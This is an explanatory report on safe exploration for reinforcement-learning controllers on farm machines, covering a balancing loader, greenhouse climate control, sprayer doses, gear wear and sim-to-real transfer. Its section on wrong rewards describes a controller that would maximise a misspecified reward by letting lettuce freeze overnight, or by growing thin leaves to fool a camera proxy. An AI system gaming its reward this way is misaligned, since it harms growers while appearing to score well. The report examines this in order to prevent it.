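# Safe exploration for learning controllers that operate agricultural machinery

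## What a learning controller does on a farm machine

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a controller tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. Because it isn't told the correct actions in advance, it has to try some whose outcome is uncertain, which engineers call exploration. Safe exploration keeps harm within stated limits during learning as well as afterwards. On a farm, the controller may operate loaders, harvesting arms, sprayers, irrigation valves or greenhouse heaters, so a bad trial can ruin a crop or a machine. This report includes stationary greenhouse equipment because much of the research with explicit safety limits concerns it.

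### One machine, step by step

A skid-steer loader is a compact four-wheeled vehicle with a bucket on a lifting arm. It steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (*Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, 2026) trained controllers that swing a five-tonne John Deere loader up onto its two front wheels and balance it there. The task is unusual for a loader, but it is simple enough that every part of the learning problem can be described in a few lines.

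Fifty times a second the controller receives an observation: the loader's pitch angle, how fast that angle is changing, the average wheel speed, and the command it sent last. It responds with an action, which here is a single number, the forward or backward position of the joystick between −100% and +100%. The machine moves, a new observation arrives, and with it comes a reward, a number that scores the step just taken. For balancing, the reward on each step is

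$$r = 4 - 0.5\,a^2 - 2\,\dot{a}^2,$$

where $a$ is the action and $\dot{a}$ is its rate of change. The controller earns 4 points for every step on which the loader stays up, less a charge for large commands and a charge for jerky ones. If the bucket touches the ground, or the loader drops back towards its rear wheels, the attempt ends and earns nothing more. Nothing in the formula explains how to balance.

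The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. For the loader it is a small neural network with two layers of 128 units, and the network's output is not quite the action itself. The network supplies a mean, and the training program draws the action at random from a bell curve around it:

$$a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta(o),\, \sigma^2).$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights, and $\sigma$ sets how widely the draws scatter. The controller explores through this scatter, because if it always sent the mean, it would gather no evidence about what a slightly harder push would have done. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the weights to make draws that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far the policy can shift in one update.

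Early in training, the controller picks its actions almost at random. Lorentz and colleagues trained theirs in a simulator, where at first every attempt to balance the loader ended in a fall. Falls became rare only after about 250 updates. Each update used 120,000 steps, enough for 300 full eight-second attempts, so the simulated loader made at least 75,000 attempts before it could balance reliably.

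When the controller chooses from a short list of actions, such as a few fixed doses of fertiliser, a common alternative is epsilon-greedy exploration. The controller picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one it currently estimates to be best. The risk differs from that of sampling from a bell curve, which mostly yields actions near the policy's current choice, because a random pick is as likely to be the largest dose as the smallest.

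### The Markov decision process

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as a tuple $M = (S, A, P, r, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states, where a state is everything about the machine and its surroundings that bears on what happens next.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the controller.
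- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the state becomes $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.
- $r(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected return,

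$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on are the rewards of successive steps, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that can happen while the controller follows $\pi$.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Farm machines don't fit this assumption well. The loader's hydraulics take 0.24 seconds, or twelve control steps, to turn a command into wheel motion, so the latest reading isn't enough to predict what the machine will do next. Lorentz and colleagues address this by giving the balancing policy 30 past readings that cover 1.8 seconds. Much of the state of soil and plants is also hidden from the controller. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) presents a crop simulator whose full state holds 203 numbers for crop and soil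 and 7 for the weather. Most of them are impossible or costly to measure in a field, and the controller receives only a selection. Theorists call a problem with a partly hidden state a partially observable Markov decision process.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much weight a controller gives to later rewards. The balancing controller uses $\gamma = 0.99$ with steps of 0.02 seconds, so a reward loses half its weight in about 1.4 seconds. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), who trained a climate controller for a simulated lettuce greenhouse, use $\gamma = 0.98$ with steps of 30 minutes, which gives a half-life of about 17 hours. The crop takes 40 days, so a reward given only at harvest would have almost no weight on the first day. They therefore give a reward every half-hour, equal to the value of the dry weight the lettuce has just gained minus the cost of the heat and carbon dioxide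 used. A simulator can calculate the gain in dry weight at any time, but a grower would have to cut and dry plants to measure it.

### What the machines act on

*Current applications and potential future directions of reinforcement learning-based Digital Twins* (Goldenits, Mallinger and colleagues, 2024) sorts 71 publications on reinforcement learning in agriculture into robotics, irrigation, greenhouse management and crop management, with robotics by far the largest group. For safety, it is more useful to sort machines by what they act on, because that determines how soon a mistake becomes visible.

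On vehicles and arms, the controller controls the machine's own position. Its actions are joystick commands, as on the loader, or joint positions, as on the strawberry-harvesting arm in *Robotic Strawberry Harvesting with Robust Vision and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each step lasts hundredths of a second, and the operator knows by the end of an attempt whether it succeeded. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting* (2025), a picking arm has 300 steps, or 15 seconds, to grasp the stem of the right berry. The attempt fails if the arm takes a green berry or runs out of time.

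A learning controller on a sprayer, irrigation valve or fertiliser spreader sets the dose that reaches the soil and plants. Goldenits and colleagues describe one that sets a drone's speed, its height and the amount of pesticide it releases. The orchard robot in *Context-Aware Adaptive Pesticide Spraying for Agricultural Robots under Changing Weather and Terrain* (2026) varies its flow rate between about 2.7 and 3.0 litres a minute, depending on the wind and the trees. It uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, rather than reinforcement learning, but a reinforcement learner would control the same valve. The controller has to choose the dose while the sprayer is moving, but it takes days to see whether the pests died and whether the leaves were damaged.

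Irrigation and fertiliser controllers act even less often. *Mimir* (2026), an irrigation system built on language models, makes one decision every 24 hours. WOFOSTGym also uses a default step of one day. The controller in its experiments chooses among 16 actions (four amounts each of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and water), and the yield is known only at the end of the season.

Greenhouse equipment acts on the air around the crop. In the lettuce study, each action sets the levels of carbon dioxide injection, ventilation, and heating (up to 150 watts per square metre). Other greenhouses add screens and lamps, and *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) stresses that all of these work through one shared climate. Opening a vent to dry the air also lets out heat and carbon dioxide, so a trial action on one actuator affects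 several variables at once. The air responds within hours but the plants respond over days and weeks, so temperature readings can look acceptable after an action that later proves to have harmed the crop.

From the loader to the greenhouse the step grows by a factor of 90,000.

### Why trial and error costs so much on a farm

Delay makes it hard to tell which action caused a result. Liu, Choi and Liu (2025), in *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control*, give the example of apples, which begin to form in spring and grow and ripen through summer and autumn. A change in heating may take days or months to show an effect on yield, and by then the controller has made many other choices. A 40-day lettuce crop at half-hour steps involves 1,920 decisions. If the grower learns only the final weight, the controller has to evaluate all of them from that one number.

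A growing season also gives the controller only one trial. An open field of maize produces one harvest a year, under weather that won't be repeated, so a good result may owe more to a mild summer than to the irrigation policy. A living crop also can't be reset between attempts the way a test rig or simulator can. The strawberry-picking researchers hung plastic fruit from magnets so that they could rearrange the scene quickly, and Lorentz and colleagues started many simulated attempts with the loader already in mid-swing to give the policy practice at the hard part. If an action kills real plants in week three, the controller can learn nothing more about growing the crop that season. Liu, Choi and Liu treat crop damage and the destruction of facilities as irreversible outcomes, and as most pressing where learning takes place on the physical farm. Solow and colleagues call training in real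 fields infeasible because seasons are too long and unconstrained exploration can kill crops and degrade soil.

The lettuce study allows a rough calculation of what "too long" means. Training took 4 million steps of 30 minutes each:

$$4{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5\ \text{h} = 2{,}000{,}000\ \text{h} \approx 83{,}300\ \text{days} \approx 228\ \text{years}.$$

At 40 days a crop, that is some 2,080 crops grown back to back, with no time allowed for cleaning and replanting. Liu, Fan and colleagues ran eight simulated greenhouses in parallel, but eight real ones would still need more than 28 years. The full study would take even longer, because its main comparison covers five versions of the controller, and each needs its own training.

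Much of the 228 years comes from the algorithm rather than from greenhouses themselves. PPO gathers a batch of experience under the current policy, learns from it, and then discards it. In the lettuce study, each batch held eight whole crops, and the full run amounts to about 260 updates. Methods that reuse old data, or that learn a model of the greenhouse and plan with it, can need far less. A method that needed a hundredth of the experience would take about 21 crops and a little over two years, which a research station could manage. But the policy is at its worst at the start, so the poorest crops would come first, at a commercial grower's expense.

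The loader is the opposite case because its weight, rather than the training time, rules out learning on the real machine. Its swing-up controller took 108 million steps to train, 27 times as many as the lettuce controller, but at 50 steps a second that is only 25 days of machine time. The loader is so heavy that a failed attempt can damage both it and whatever stands near it.

### Where exploration happens, and what "safe" promises

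A controller can explore in a simulator, where its random actions do no harm. A greenhouse study, for example, can simulate thousands of crops without risking a real plant. A controller can also learn from recorded data. It then takes no new actions, so it depends on how varied the actions of earlier operators or experiments were. *Advancing site-specific disease and pest management in precision agriculture* (2025) reports a spraying network, trained on data from field experiments, that used 14% less pesticide on wheat with equal pest control. Finally, the controller can explore on the real machine, where the data reflect actual farm conditions but its actions can cause real damage.

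Projects often mix these. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (2023) describes an irrigation controller trained in a simulator, although it calls a real almond orchard the ideal place for training. The simulator was calibrated on two months of soil-moisture readings from six trees and run with ten years of weather data. The loader project also needed trial commands on the physical machine, which drove back and forth for about an hour and a half, before its simulator could reproduce the hydraulics.

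The choice of place bears on what the word "safe" has to cover. Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, of which the last is the finished controller. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the harm to expect from running policy $\pi$, added up in the way the return adds up reward, and let $d$ be the most harm the farmer will accept. A method is safe once learned if

$$J_c(\pi_K) \le d.$$

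It is safe while learning if

$$J_c(\pi_k) \le d \quad \text{for every } k = 0, 1, \dots, K.$$

The second condition includes the first and is much stricter, because it also applies to the clumsy early policies. Kushwaha and colleagues include both in their definition of the field's goal, which is to satisfy constraints "during training and deployment". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise gives the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly, which it considers unacceptable. Published results often show only that the first condition is met. For example, the climate violations that Liu, Fan and colleagues report are those of trained controllers, and the early policies acted only on simulated lettuce.

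The weaker promise is enough for training in a simulator, provided the simulator is accurate, because only the finished policy touches a crop. Learning from records is similar, except that the policy may meet conditions the records never covered as soon as it starts work. The almond project's designers expected a gap of this sort between simulator and orchard, so they added a safety mechanism to the irrigation controller. A controller that continues to learn in the field has to keep the stronger promise. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it is uncertain how a system will respond, every interaction with it is in effect exploratory, whether or not anyone has added random variation. It also says that methods that protect each trial by tightening the limits against a pessimistic forecast often become too conservative. A greenhouse controller restricted in this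 way may use its few crops a year to repeat settings the grower already knew.

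## How exploration damages crops, overuses chemicals and breaks equipment

How tightly a farmer should restrict a learning controller depends on what damage a bad trial can do and how quickly. A greenhouse can freeze within an hour, and a sprayer can double its dose within seconds. A gearbox can fail after a few minutes of commands that are each harmless on their own.

### A cold night in a lettuce greenhouse

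The simulated greenhouse of Liu, Fan and colleagues includes an equation for air temperature, and a reader can use it to work out the result of one bad step. With their parameter values it is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1}{30{,}000}\Big[u_{\text{heat}} - (1.29\,u_{\text{vent}} + 6.1)(T - T_{\text{out}}) + 0.2\,I\Big].$$

$T$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the inside and outside temperatures, $u_{\text{heat}}$ is the heating in watts per square metre, $u_{\text{vent}}$ is the ventilation in millimetres per second, and $I$ is the sunlight. The 6.1 represents heat lost through the cover even when the vents are shut. The 30,000 is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, in joules per square metre of floor.

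Suppose it is dark and −5 °C outside, and the controller tries full ventilation (7.5 mm/s) with no heating. The heating and sunlight terms vanish, and the temperature decays towards that of the outside air:

$$T(t) = -5 + (T_0 + 5)\,e^{-kt}, \qquad k = \frac{1.29 \times 7.5 + 6.1}{30{,}000} \approx 0.000526 \text{ per second}.$$

A step lasts 1,800 seconds. If the house starts at 15 °C, it ends the step at $-5 + 20\,e^{-0.947} \approx 2.8$ °C. If it starts at 10 °C, the lowest temperature the study allows, it ends at about 0.8 °C. The same equation gives the results of the other extreme actions, again from 15 °C:

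| Action | After 30 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Vents open, heating off | 2.8 °C | −2.0 °C |
| Vents open, full heating | 8.6 °C | 6.1 °C |
| Vents shut, heating off | 8.9 °C | 4.6 °C |
| Vents shut, full heating | 16.4 °C | 17.4 °C |

With the vents fully open, even full heating can't keep the greenhouse above 4.5 °C, so a rule that only forbids switching off the heating wouldn't protect the crop. The equation also assumes one temperature for the whole greenhouse, whereas plants near a real vent would cool faster, and warm soil would slow the cooling elsewhere.

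An untrained controller could easily try the worst combination, which is opening the vents fully with the heating off. Suppose each command ranges from −1 to +1, the policy aims at the middle of both ranges with a standard deviation of 1, and the software clips any draw beyond the ends. About 16% of draws then land on "vents fully open" and another 16% on "heating off". The two coincide in one step out of 40, and at least once on about half of 14-hour nights. Two such steps in a row, enough to take the air below freezing, would occur on about one night in 60.

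The damage depends on the crop and on how long the cold lasts. If the controller responds to the single bad step by shutting the vents and heating at full power, the greenhouse takes another 46 minutes to get back to 10 °C, so the plants spend a little over an hour below that limit. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, calls cold damage above 0 °C chilling injury and distinguishes it from freeze injury, in which ice forms in the plant. Lettuce would probably survive an hour of chill. Cucumber is more sensitive, and a few hours near 4 °C can damage its seedlings. For tomatoes and peppers, the stage of growth matters too. According to the Government of Ontario's *Extreme temperature effects on tomato and pepper crops*, temperatures below 10 °C during flowering can interfere with pollination and deform the fruit. Young plants tolerate more cold. In *Physiological and Reproductive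 Responses of Tomato and Pepper Transplants to Low-Temperature Conditioning*, the longer seedlings were kept at 5 °C, the fewer flowers and fruit they later set, but exposures of up to four days for tomato and three for pepper did the least lasting harm.

The second bad step is more serious. The air cools from 15 °C to 0 °C in 44 minutes. The FAO notes that lettuce can suffer damage near 0 °C, while *Frost Injury to Lettuce*, from the University of California's UC IPM, describes it as fairly tolerant of frost. The speed of cooling may explain much of the difference. According to UC IPM, plants may escape injury when the temperature drops gradually, but a sudden drop freezes the leaves. The FAO adds that plants harden during cold periods. Greenhouse lettuce that cools by 17 °C in an hour has no time to harden.

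Vegetable Crops Hotline's *Chilling Injury on Young Warm-season Vegetable Plants* describes a test over nearly the same temperature range, but lasting a whole night. Researchers put seedlings of 19 cucumber varieties outdoors while the air cooled from 60 °F to 30 °F (about 16 °C to −1 °C). By morning most had wilted, and after 24 hours back in the greenhouse only about a third of the varieties had recovered and begun to grow.

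Frost symptoms on lettuce take a few days to appear, and UC IPM knows of no practical remedy once they do. A controller that acts every half hour could make a decision that leads to frost damage, then make 144 more over the next three days before anyone can see the harm.

Heat builds up almost as fast. On a sunny day with 500 watts of sunlight per square metre and 15 °C outside, closing the vents and running the heating at full power would warm the greenhouse from 20 °C to 31 °C in one step and to 39 °C in two. In the lettuce model, photosynthesis peaks near 22.5 °C and stops at about 42 °C. Real lettuce may also run to seed, but that usually takes days of heat rather than an hour.

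High humidity damages crops by promoting disease. If the controller shuts the vents and turns off the heating on the cold night, air at 15 °C and 80% relative humidity cools to its dew point of 11.6 °C in roughly 15 minutes, and water begins to condense on the roof and on cold leaves. Fungi such as grey mould generally need hours of wetness to infect a leaf, so one damp step matters less than a policy that saves heat this way every night. Liu, Fan and colleagues link high humidity to condensation and disease, but their simulation doesn't model disease, so it can't show the resulting crop loss.

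### Why a spray overdose is permanent

A sprayer's dose depends on its speed as well as its valve. In one minute a machine travelling at $v$ kilometres an hour covers $1000v/60$ metres. A nozzle that serves a strip $w$ metres wide therefore treats $1000vw/60$ square metres, which is $vw/600$ hectares. If it releases $q$ litres a minute, the dose in litres per hectare is

$$D = \frac{600\,q}{v\,w}.$$

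If nozzles 0.5 metres apart each spray 1 litre a minute, the dose is 100 litres per hectare at 12 km/h and 200 at 6 km/h. A controller that explores only the driving speed therefore also changes the dose, unless something corrects the flow. Many sprayers have a rate controller that does this, but a learner that commands the valve directly replaces it. At a steady speed, the orchard robot described earlier changes its dose by only about 11%, whereas halving its speed at the same flow would double the dose.

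Total chemical use can be correct even when the dose is uneven. Suppose the intended dose is 150 litres per hectare, which a nozzle with a constant flow rate delivers at a steady 8 km/h. A controller that spends half its time at 4 km/h and half at 12 km/h has the same average speed and empties the tank at the same rate. But a quarter of the ground receives 300 litres per hectare, twice the intended dose, and the rest receives 100.

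The concentration in the tank doesn't change, so spraying twice as many litres of diluted mixture applies twice as much active ingredient. A selective herbicide kills weeds but spares the crop only within a range of doses. Above that range, the crop may yellow, scorch or stop growing. Leaves also hold a limited amount of liquid, and the excess drips onto the soil, where rain can wash it into ditches or groundwater. Rain can wash fertiliser away too, and Liu, Choi and Liu list several nitrogen studies that try to reduce leaching. If the dose is too low, pests or weeds survive and the grower may have to spray again.

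An overdose can't be recalled because the valve can add chemical but can't remove it. If $u_t \ge 0$ is the amount applied to a patch at step $t$, the running total is

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + u_t,$$

and no later action can bring it down. A greenhouse controller that has opened a vent by mistake can at least close it again.

The delay before symptoms appear lets the damage spread. A sprayer with a 24-metre boom travelling at 12 km/h covers 28.8 hectares an hour, leaving out turns and refills. If scorched leaves take three days to show and the sprayer works eight hours a day, it will have treated about 690 hectares by then. A controller that chose doses at random on 5% of that ground would have sprayed about 35 hectares this way before it had any evidence that the highest doses were harmful.

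### Wear, tipping and hydraulic overload

On fast machines, exploration can cause damage even when every command is moderate. Suppose exploration adds white noise, a random deviation at each step that is independent of the last. If the deviations have a standard deviation of 20% of a joystick's travel, the change from one command to the next has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 20 \approx 28\%$. On average, two out of three independent draws are higher or lower than both their neighbours, so at 50 commands a second the signal changes direction about 33 times a second. A valve that follows this signal moves rapidly back and forth, which wears its seals and moving parts.

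Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, analysed how random motions damage the gears of Leo, a two-legged walking robot at Delft University of Technology. Gear teeth have a small gap between them, known as backlash. When the motor reverses, the teeth separate, cross the gap and meet again on the other side under high stress. Each impact uses up part of the metal's fatigue life. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, report that Leo's gearboxes withstand only five minutes of learning from scratch.

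Much of this wear is avoidable. Meijdam identifies three sources of stress during learning. The task may load the machine, the controller may have to encounter harmful states before it learns to avoid them, and random motions add further stress. Only the random motions are unnecessary. Of five modified algorithms, two reduced wear without making learning noticeably worse. One smoothed the commands with a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes, and the other kept each command close to the previous one. Leo's predicted time between failures rose 108-fold, to 39,000 seconds (nearly 11 hours).

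Limiting the size of commands isn't enough to prevent such wear. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller directly on a robot neck moved by four tendons. They kept the tendon forces between 10 and 40 newtons and limited changes to 5 newtons a step, at 30 steps a second. When the controller explored with white noise, they still had to stop the run early because the rapid changes were rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. With noise that depends on the robot's state and stays consistent for longer, the controller trained for two hours and the neck reached its targets with an average error below 3 millimetres.

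Exploring with white noise also yields little information for the wear it causes. A heavy machine responds slowly, so successive random changes to its commands partly cancel out. If a hydraulic drive effectively averaged 12 commands, the standard deviation of the noise in its output would be only $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 29%, of that in the commands.

Smoother exploration noise can make a machine's movements less jerky but also carry it further. *Fade to...Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) compared white noise with "red" noise, which drifts slowly instead of jumping, in 6,000 simulated training runs with a robot arm and a robot hand. Red noise cut the jerkiness of the movements during training to 32% of the white-noise level, and the trained controllers did no worse. But when noise alone drove the arm, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 centimetres with white noise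 and 61.4 centimetres with red. For a picking arm, the extra distance could be enough to hit a trellis wire or a post.

Koryakovskiy and colleagues found the same conflict on Leo. Slowly drifting noise gave the highest return but the most falls, and keeping each command close to the last greatly reduced gear fatigue but led to many falls. The conflict isn't absolute, because one of their methods, which also used time-correlated noise, beat epsilon-greedy on all three of return, fatigue and falls. In a greenhouse, though, drifting noise is the more dangerous kind. The vents move only once every half-hour, so chatter hardly matters, but noise that holds them open for two steps instead of one takes the air below freezing.

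Vehicles can also tip over. A loader tips forward when the load multiplied by its distance ahead of the front axle exceeds the machine's weight multiplied by the distance of its centre of gravity behind that axle. A 5-tonne machine with its centre of gravity 1 metre behind the axle and its bucket 2 metres in front tips at a load of 2.5 tonnes, so 1.5 tonnes looks safe. But if the controller lowers the bucket at 1 metre a second and then stops it within a tenth of a second, the deceleration roughly doubles the load's downward force. The 1.5 tonnes briefly act like 3, and the rear wheels start to lift. Random commands typically cause sudden stops like this. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Brinkschulte, Graf and Geimer, describes a learning controller that uses the same physics to reduce damage, sending force pulses through a wheel loader's lifting cylinders to shift load between the axles.

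The risk of collision depends on how long a wrong steering command lasts. At 12 km/h, a vehicle travels less than 7 centimetres in a fiftieth of a second, so a random command that lasts only that long has little effect. If the same command lasts a second, the vehicle travels more than 3 metres, which exceeds the width of many crop rows.

Hydraulic overload comes from stopping moving oil too abruptly. When a valve closes faster than a pressure wave can travel along the pipe and back, the pressure rises by

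$$\Delta p = \rho\, c\, \Delta v,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the liquid, $c$ is the speed of the pressure wave, and $\Delta v$ is the loss of flow speed. For oil with a density of 870 kilograms per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,300 metres a second and a flow stopped from 3 metres a second, the rise is about 34 bar on top of the working pressure. Relief valves limit such peaks, but very short ones can pass before the valve has opened. Irrigation pipes suffer the same effect, known as water hammer, when a controller snaps a valve shut.

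### Exploration, a wrong reward and unfamiliar conditions

A learning controller can also cause harm without exploring, and that harm needs a different remedy. On the cold night, exploration causes the harm if the policy favours heating on average but a random draw opens the vents. In a trained controller, the engineer can prevent this harm by turning off the random variation. Early in training, turning it off helps much less, because the policy's preferred action is little better than a guess.

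When the reward is badly specified, a controller can do harm by learning to maximise it. In the lettuce study, for example, the reward rises with dry weight, and the growth equation has no term for frost injury. In the dark at −2 °C, the simulated lettuce respires at less than a third of its rate at 15 °C, so it loses less weight overnight, and it grows normally once the air warms up. Holding the house at 15 °C would cost about 0.8 cents per square metre every half-hour, so a controller that considers only profit should let the crop freeze, provided that the air is warm again by sunrise. Liu, Fan and colleagues prevent this with a separate cost for leaving the permitted climate range. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2025) points out that growers can't measure the dry weight of a living crop, so on a real farm the reward also needs a substitute for it. If the substitute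 were leaf area in a camera image, a controller might learn to grow broad, thin leaves.

A good score doesn't rule out such behaviour. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* warns that a small gain in return may come from a shifted temperature setting or a shortcut in the use of screens. Its experiments compared tomato controllers trained on the simulator's usual reward with others whose reward also scored temperature, humidity, screens and other components separately. Their average returns were nearly equal, at 168.8 and 169.5, but the two groups operated their thermal screens differently. Simple decision rules explained 65% of the variation in screen actions under the usual reward and 84% under the other.

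The third cause of harm is a situation that training didn't cover. Liu, Fan and colleagues trained and tested their controllers on one 40-day weather record from Bleiswijk in the Netherlands, with small random changes, and gave them a perfect forecast for the next six hours. If one of these controllers ran a real greenhouse during an unforecast frost, it might open the vents to dry the air, as it had learned to do before mild nights, and chill the crop. This could happen even with a sensible reward and no random actions.

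Differences between the simulator and the real greenhouse can have the same effect. When the auditing study fitted its simulator to records from real greenhouses, the typical error in predicted carbon dioxide fell by 563 parts per million. That is about half the width of the range allowed in the lettuce study, so a controller trained before the correction could have learned to give the wrong doses for a real greenhouse.

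An engineer can often tell these causes apart by replaying the event in a simulator. If the harm disappears when the engineer turns off the random variation, exploration caused it. If the harm persists under the exact training conditions while the score stays high, the reward is misspecified. If the controller behaves well under training conditions and fails only when the simulator uses the farm's weather or machine response, the cause is conditions that training didn't cover. The causes can also combine, as when a random action pushes the greenhouse into a state that was absent from training.

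### The record of real losses

None of the studies discussed here documents a farm that lost a crop, overdosed a field or wrecked a machine because a controller was exploring. Liu, Choi and Liu warn of irreversible damage but give no real case of it. Robohub, a robotics news site, says that exploration which breaks a robot's limits often ends in major system failure, but this claim is about robots in general.

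The best evidence of physical damage comes from laboratory machines, in Leo's gearboxes and the robot neck's tendons. For crops, the closest evidence comes from accidents with ordinary equipment. Michigan State University Extension's *Symptoms and consequences of chilling or freezing injury on greenhouse crops* describes greenhouses hit during a polar vortex, a spell of arctic air, when boilers and heaters failed or cold air leaked in. No learning controller was involved, but the trial action on the cold night causes the same loss of heating and inflow of cold air.

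The lack of reported losses is weak evidence of safety, because most controllers have explored in simulators. Researchers may also leave failed trials unpublished, and a grower might record a frozen crop as a heating fault. Even if ten real crops were grown under exploring controllers without a loss, that result would be compatible with a true loss rate of about one in four at the 95% confidence level.

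## Training in simulators and on farm records before using the machine

In sim-to-real transfer, a developer trains a policy in a simulator and runs only the finished version on the farm. This avoids exploration on the real machine, but any errors in the simulator carry over to the policy. The weakness of farm records is that they contain few examples of actions that would ruin a crop, because growers seldom take them.

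### How sim-to-real transfer works

Lorentz and colleagues had no manufacturer's model of the loader, so they built their own from measurements. They measured the wheels and body with a tape measure and used truck scales to find the mass and centre of gravity. In the simulator, they represented the loader as a box on four cylinders, with a flat plate for its rear underside.

Lorentz and colleagues modelled the hydraulics by training a small neural network to predict the wheel speed a fiftieth of a second ahead. Fitting a model to measurements in this way is called system identification. The training data came from the hour and a half of test driving described earlier, in which the joystick commands were a mixture of steps, ramps, waves and pauses. Adding 20 minutes of data recorded while the loader balanced improved the balancing controller slightly. On new recordings, the network's average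 error was about 0.084 radians per second, or 2% of the fastest wheel speed the controller later had to hold.

Some of the test commands pushed the joystick to its limit, so identification is also exploration on the real machine. The risk was small because all four wheels were on the ground, where a full command only drives the loader forwards or backwards. Identification can also work with smaller commands, as when the same team taught a 100-kilogram electric robot to balance after 5.5 minutes of test driving at no more than 30% of full command.

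No measurement is exact, so the developer varies the simulator's parameters during training, which is known as domain randomisation. If $\xi$ stands for the parameters and $p$ for the distribution they come from, training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the highest average return:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta;\, \xi)\big].$$

At the start of every simulated attempt, Lorentz and colleagues randomly varied the loader's centre of gravity (within 2 millimetres of the measured value horizontally and 20 vertically), inertia (within 10%) and arm angle (within 1° of 30°). They also pushed the simulated loader with random forces of up to 1,000 newtons and added noise to its sensor readings. Controllers trained without sensor noise did not work reliably on the real machine. Because training optimises average performance, a policy can score well and still fail on a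 rare combination of parameters. It also gets no practice outside the chosen ranges.

Lorentz and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of four skills: swinging up, balancing, driving while balanced, and landing. Simple rules switch between them. For example, the balancing policy takes over when the pitch angle reaches −30°. They tested the swing-up policy on 1,000 randomised simulated loaders, and all of them reached that angle. They ran the policies on the real loader only after this test, without further training.

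A short calculation shows why a good score in the simulator can't guarantee a safe first run. Suppose that at every step the simulator's probability for any event differs from the real machine's by at most $\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps, the real attempt then departs from the simulated one with a probability of at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$, so

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure}) \;\le\; P_{\text{sim}}(\text{failure}) + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H.$$

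With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra term is 33 percentage points for an eight-second balancing attempt of 400 steps and 85 points for a lettuce crop of 1,920 half-hour steps. These are worst cases. A controller that keeps measuring the machine corrects most small errors, so the true gap is usually much smaller, but the developer has to test on the machine to find out how large it is.

### The loader on two wheels

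Before testing, Lorentz and colleagues fitted a bar with a rolling tube to the back of the loader to stop it tipping over backwards. They put wheels on both sides of the bucket to protect the arm in a forward fall, and a physical switch let them enable autonomous control only when needed. They left the bar and the bucket wheels out of the simulator so that the policy couldn't learn to rely on them.

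Switching the controller off after a fault in mid-balance would have been unsafe. Without commands, the loader fell back onto its rear wheels so hard that the front wheels bounced, and Lorentz and colleagues warn that such an impact can severely damage the machine. Their landing policy drives the loader forward at full speed to bring the rear wheels down, then puts it into full reverse to soften the impact.

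They tested the swing-up at three arm angles:

| Arm angle | Position relative to training range (29° to 31°) | Successes | Falls onto the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28° | 1° below | 11 of 11 | 0 |
| 31° | at the upper edge | 12 of 12 | 0 |
| 34° | 3° above | 11 of 14 | 3 |

In all three failures the loader swung too far. Lorentz and colleagues attribute this to the higher arm, which increases the machine's inertia and makes the swing harder to stop. If the arm angle had made no difference, all three failures would have fallen in the 34° group about one time in 21. The numbers alone are therefore only moderate evidence, though the physical explanation makes them more convincing.

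The failures show that success in a randomised simulator is weak evidence of success under conditions the developer didn't randomise. The policy succeeded every time at 28°, which was outside its training range, but its simulator scores would not have revealed the problem at 34°. The engineers could have foreseen that angle, because it is the upper stop of the arm's joint. The arm also had a sensor that measured its angle, but the policy didn't receive the reading. Training over the full range from 28° to 34° might have prevented the falls, and a rule that blocks a swing-up when the arm is above 31° would have. Even inside the tested range, 23 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12% at the 95% confidence level.

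Lorentz and colleagues also compared their policies with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to plan a short way ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Their version planned 0.8 seconds ahead and could neither swing the loader up nor land it, so a human operator did both. Once the loader was on two wheels, the methods balanced it about equally well. The learned policy held wheel speeds of up to 4 radians per second, compared with 3.5 for MPC, and crossed bumps 75 centimetres high that MPC couldn't climb. MPC was steadier during the fastest spins.

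This comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of a better model. The learned policies had trained with the neural network fitted to the loader's hydraulics, whereas the MPC model treated the hydraulics as a simple lag with one time constant. The MPC model also allowed contact only at the front wheels, which rules out any manoeuvre that starts or ends on all four wheels. A planner with a fuller model might narrow the gap.

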